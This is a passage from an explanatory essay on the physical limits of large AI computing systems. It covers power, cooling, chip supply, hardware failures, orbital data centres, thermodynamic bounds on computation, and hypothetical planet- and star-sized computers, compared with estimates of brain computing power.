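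Developers could make models much larger before they ran out of memory. At half a byte per parameter, a GB200 rack has room for 27 trillion parameters, nearly ten times as many as Kimi K3 has. But larger models are slower. Erdil found that the shortest possible time per token grows roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, which fits measurements of models with up to 540 billion parameters. The table applies this rule to much larger models, starting from Kimi K3's measured speed. For training, the table assumes that the amount of text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so computation grows as the square of that number.

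| Memory the model fills | Parameters | Tokens per second, at best | Training computation, relative to Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a rack, as Kimi K3 does | 2.8 trillion | 118 | 1 |
| One rack | 27 trillion | 38 | 90 |
| A building with 700 racks | 19,000 trillion | 1.4 | 45 million |

On this rough extrapolation, a model that filled a rack would still write more than four times as fast as a person thinks, but one that filled a building would be six times slower than a person. Erdil's rule applies to dense models, and a mixture of experts that used only a small share of its parameters for each token could be faster. Training would be the greater obstacle, because a company could fit a building-sized model into its data centre long before it had the computing power to train one.

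## What limits the size of a computing system in the end

A company that wanted to train such models would need a much larger machine, and would run short of electricity long before it reached any limit set by physics.

### Electricity, cooling and chips

Colossus 2, the largest campus, has about 1.2 gigawatts of computing equipment. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt, and a long high-voltage line typically carries one or two. A 10-gigawatt campus would therefore need at least five such lines, or power stations of its own. New lines take years to plan and build because they cross many people's land. For this reason, Epoch AI spread its 10-gigawatt design over 23 existing power stations.

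Beyond that, the limit is the supply of a whole country. Power stations in the United States generate about 500 gigawatts on average, or 400 times what Colossus 2 can draw. At the present pace of one doubling every seven months, the largest site's computing capacity grows 11-fold in two years. If chips also become twice as efficient every two years, the power of the largest site grows 5.4-fold in that time:

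years to reach 500 GW = 2 × ln(400) ÷ ln(5.4) ≈ 7

One site can't use all of a country's electricity, so growth at this pace has to slow down sooner than that.

Nearly all the electricity turns into heat. A litre of water that warms by 10 degrees carries away 42 kilojoules, so a gigawatt site cooled by water alone has to pump about 24,000 litres past its equipment every second. The site can reuse the water once it has cooled. If the operator cools it by evaporation, about 35,000 cubic metres evaporate a day, enough to fill 14 Olympic swimming pools. Dry coolers with fans save the water but need more electricity and space.

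Chips are scarce too. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin racks contains nearly 300,000 GPUs, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI processors. New factories take years to build. The shortage limits the total size of all sites more than the size of any one site, since a rich enough buyer could put all its chips in one place.

### More parts, more failures

If parts fail independently and the whole machine stops whenever one of them fails,

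time between stops = average time to failure of one part ÷ number of parts

Suppose a chip, with its share of cables and power supplies, lasts five years on average. A machine with 100,000 chips then stops every 26 minutes, and one with a million stops every two and a half minutes.

The time needed to recover from failures sets a maximum useful size. If each recovery takes ten minutes, roughly as long as Google's Gemini 2.5 run would have had to wait for replacement chips, a machine with 260,000 chips would spend about as much time recovering as working. If recovery takes 30 seconds, a machine can have 5 million chips before it reaches that point. Dividing the machine into independent learners, as in Decoupled DiLoCo, raises the limit further. Failures therefore limit how closely the parts of a large machine can depend on one another more than they limit the number of parts.

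### Heat and shape

A machine produces heat throughout its volume and loses it through its surface. If it doubles in length, width and height, it produces eight times as much heat but has only four times the surface, so twice as much heat has to pass through each square metre.

The 4,000 Rubin racks of a gigawatt site would fit into a cube less than 19 metres wide if packed solid. About 440 kilowatts of heat would then have to leave through each square metre of the cube's surface, more than 400 times the power of bright sunlight on the same area.

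The essay *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* calculates the largest ball that could cool itself in empty space by radiation alone. The ball produces P watts per cubic metre, and each square metre of its surface radiates σT⁴ watts, where T is the temperature in kelvins and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Setting the heat produced equal to the heat lost gives

P × 4/3 πR³ = σT⁴ × 4πR², so R = 3σT⁴ ÷ P

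The essay uses 3,600 kelvins, above which any material made of molecules would melt. Real processors need to stay much cooler, so the table also has a column for 350 kelvins (77 °C).

| Material | Heat per cubic metre | Largest radius at 3,600 K | Largest radius at 350 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor chip | 100 MW | 29 cm | 0.03 mm |
| Rubin rack | 140 kW | 200 m | 1.8 cm |
| Human brain | 14 kW | 2 km | 18 cm |
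| Building at Abilene | 0.23 kW | 125 km | 11 m |

Brains and data centres can be larger than this because blood or water carries the heat out, but the pipes take up room. In the essay's model, pipes fill a larger share of the ball as it grows, until the volume left for computing grows only as R². From then on, the ball gains computing power no faster than a flat machine would.

A large system can do more computing if its components run more slowly, because they give off less heat and pipes take up less of the space. In the essay's example, hypothetical components give off 62 kilowatts per cubic metre at full speed. In a ball of these with a radius of one kilometre, pipes would fill more than 99 per cent of the space. At 3 per cent of full speed, the components would give off a thousandth of the heat, and pipes would fill 14 per cent of the space. By the essay's formula, the slower ball would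 do more than five times as much computing in total.

Today's data centres are far below this limit. A building at Abilene gives off about a sixtieth as much heat per litre as a brain.

### Computing in orbit

Satellites need no grid connection. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Project Suncatcher, which would put the company's TPUs on clusters of solar-powered satellites. The satellites would orbit along the line between day and night, in almost constant sunlight. A solar panel there can collect up to eight times as much energy in a year as one at middle latitudes on Earth.

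Google launched a prototype satellite carrying four TPUs on 1 October 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). The company plans to experiment with it for a year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Google is taking the data center race off-planet*). The launch was the first of three planned (Kitson, 2026, *Google readies for first of three launches to form orbital data centre*).

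SpaceX has a far larger plan, called Starmind. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator for satellite communications, allowed SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives their size as 70 to 75 metres and their altitude as 500 to 1,002 kilometres. SpaceX has until November 2033 to launch the first satellite, until 2038 to launch half of them and until 2040 to launch the rest (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*).

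Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that satellites training a model together need links of about 10 terabits per second each. Commercial laser links for satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second. The equipment used in data centres is faster but needs a much stronger signal. Because a laser beam spreads out, a receiver ten times closer collects a hundred times as much light, so the satellites have to fly close together. In a laboratory test over a short distance, Google's equipment sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction.

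The example cluster has 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometre, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a SpaceX Starlink v2 mini satellite has 28 kilowatts of solar power. If each satellite in the cluster had that much, together they could power only ten Rubin racks. The satellites lie in a plane, so their number grows as the square of the radius. A gigawatt would take about 36,000 of them in a cluster 42 kilometres across, about twenty times the width of the Abilene site. Signals would cross it in 0.14 milliseconds, which is fast enough to exchange gradients at every step but too slow to split each layer of a model across the cluster.

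In the vacuum of space, a computer can lose heat only by radiation. A flat panel at 60 °C radiates at most 700 watts per square metre from each side, so one Rubin rack would need at least 160 square metres of panel. Its solar cells would need about five times that area, which suggests that radiator size alone doesn't rule out computing in orbit. Moving the heat from a few small, very hot chips to a large panel with light, reliable equipment is harder, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave this problem for later work. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes saving mass by combining solar cells, chips and radiators in the same panels. Such a machine is flat, so its surface area can grow in proportion to its volume.

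**Radiation and repairs.** Google's engineers put a TPU in a proton beam to imitate radiation in orbit. Its memory first showed irregularities at almost three times the dose they expect over five years. But undetected calculation errors occurred about once for every 17 rads, and the chip would receive about 150 rads a year. One chip would make such an error every 41 days, and a machine with 300,000 chips would make one every 12 seconds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think this rate is probably acceptable for running models but say its effect on training needs more study. Technicians can't replace broken chips in orbit, so the builder would have to launch spares.

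**Cost.** Launching a gigawatt of satellites like the Starlink v2 mini would cost about $74 billion at $3,600 per kilogram, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google use as today's launch price. That is three times the cost of a complete gigawatt data centre on the ground, including its chips, based on Epoch AI's prices. At $200 per kilogram, launching the satellites would cost $4 billion, which is comparable to the $3 to $15 billion that electricity for a data centre on the ground would cost over the satellites' five-year life. The Google team thinks launch prices could fall that far by about 2035 if SpaceX's Starship rocket flies 180 times a year. These launch costs exclude the satellites themselves, and the chips and radiators would add weight.

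Orbit is better suited to running trained models than to training them. A satellite that could power a rack of servers could hold its own copy of a large model and would mainly exchange text with the ground.

### The least energy and the most operations

Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least

energy = k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

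A gigawatt of Rubin chips does 5 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second at peak, so each operation takes 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is 70 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing a single bit. An 8-bit operation erases many bits in an ordinary circuit, perhaps hundreds, so the gap is probably a factor of between a hundred thousand and a million. If efficiency doubles every two years, closing even a hundred-thousand-fold gap would take about 33 years.

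In principle, a computer could use less energy than this by never erasing anything. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done entirely in reversible steps, whose outputs determine their inputs. But a computer also has to correct errors, which erases information.

Energy limits speed as well as efficiency. In 1962 Hans-Joachim Bremermann combined Einstein's equation E = mc² with the uncertainty principle and concluded that one kilogram of matter can process at most

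c² ÷ h = 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second,

where h is Planck's constant. Critics objected that such arguments misread the uncertainty principle. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin later proved a related result on firmer ground. A system with average energy E needs at least

time = h ÷ (4 × E)

to change into a clearly distinguishable state. Each joule therefore allows at most 6 × 10³³ operations per second, although theorists have since described schemes that would avoid even this bound.

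In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied the Margolus-Levitin bound to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. If all its mass became energy for computing, it could do 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on 2 × 10³¹ bits. Its memory would be a plasma at about 600 million kelvins, which Lloyd likens to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, the output of the Sun. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that the limits are lower still, by a factor of a thousand for parallel computing and a billion for sequential computing.

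Distance matters even in Lloyd's one-litre computer, where a signal takes ten billion times as long to cross the machine as a bit takes to change. Compressing its one kilogram of matter into a black hole would make the two times similar without changing the number of operations per second, but the machine could then store only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits.

Lloyd also estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, with a bit on each atomic nucleus, could do about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat, more than a hundred times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. To avoid this, a real machine of this kind would have to be almost perfectly reversible or far slower.

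### Computers the size of planets and solar systems

Sandberg used such limits to sketch very large computers. One, called Zeus, is a ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. It could not be much larger, because gravity would crush a solid diamond ball with a radius of more than about 9,800 kilometres.

Zeus is laid out like a brain, with its processors in a layer 1,350 metres thick at the surface and the connections between them filling the inside. Only one link in a hundred is long, but the long links take up 2,200 times as much space as the processors. If the number of processors grows with volume, the volume of these links grows as the fourth power of the radius, and so as the 4/3 power of the number of processors. Geometry gives the same exponent for white matter.

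Sandberg gives Zeus 5 × 10³⁷ processing units, each 0.3 millimetres across and changing state a trillion times a second. At that size, the layer has room for only about 5 × 10²⁸ of them.

To keep errors rare, Zeus runs at 4 kelvins, just above the temperature of empty space. At that temperature, its surface can radiate only about 10 gigawatts, as much as Epoch AI's design uses. That is enough to erase 2.6 × 10³² bits per second. Each unit could erase only one bit every 200 million steps, so nearly all of Zeus's computing would have to be reversible.

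Sandberg's second design, Uranos, is a swarm of separate machines around a star, as far out as the Earth is from the Sun. It can use 3 × 10²⁵ watts and erase 30 trillion times as many bits per second as Zeus, but messages between distant parts take 11 minutes on average.

In 1997 Robert Bradbury proposed the "matrioshka brain", a design named after Russian nesting dolls that uses a star's energy more than once. Several shells of computers surround the star. The innermost runs on starlight, and each of the others runs on the waste heat of the shell inside it. A shell that receives less heat per square metre stays cooler, so the coldest shells have to be enormous. For a single shell around the Sun, Sandberg calculated that the number of bits erased per second is greatest at 6 kelvins, which requires a radius of 629 light-hours.

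| Machine | Width | Time for a signal to cross | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene site | 2 km | 10 µs | 0.8 GW |
| Gigawatt satellite cluster | 42 km | 0.14 ms | 1 GW |
| Zeus | 18,000 km | 60 ms | 10 GW |
| Uranos | 300 million km | 17 minutes | 3 × 10¹⁶ GW |
| Shell at 6 kelvins | 1.4 trillion km | 52 days | 4 × 10¹⁷ GW |

A signal crosses Zeus in about the time that a typical cortical signal takes to cross a human brain. A planet-sized mind could therefore combine information from all its parts about as often as a person does, although its processors would go through 60 billion steps during each crossing. The star-powered machines have far more energy, but any thought involving the whole machine would take minutes or weeks.

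### Limits that matter in the next ten years

Landauer's limit is too far away to affect the comparison with brains soon. If efficiency doubled every two years for ten years, it would improve 32-fold and still be at least several thousand times short of the limit. The limits on speed and those set by gravity are much further away. Putting computers in orbit might ease the shortage of power towards the end of the decade, but SpaceX's licence would allow it to have only one satellite up by late 2033.

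Electricity is the most important limit. Suppose the largest site grows from 1.2 to 10 gigawatts in ten years while efficiency doubles every two years. Its computing capacity would be about 260 times that of Colossus 2. If capacity instead kept doubling every seven months, it would be about 145,000 times as large. Even with the same efficiency gains, the site would then need 5,600 gigawatts, more than all the world's power stations now generate on average. The table shows the result at peak 8-bit speed.

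| Brain estimate | Colossus 2 today | 10 gigawatts in ten years | Present growth for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 3 million brains | 750 million | 400 billion |
| Dettmers, 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s | 3 brains | 700 | 400,000 |

If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the site has far more computing power than any single brain, even if power runs short. On Dettmers's figure, the electricity supply determines whether the largest machine of the 2030s matches hundreds of brains or hundreds of thousands.

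Failures affect how much of that capacity can work on one problem. Ten gigawatts of Rubin racks would contain nearly 3 million GPUs. If each lasted five years on average, one would fail about every minute.
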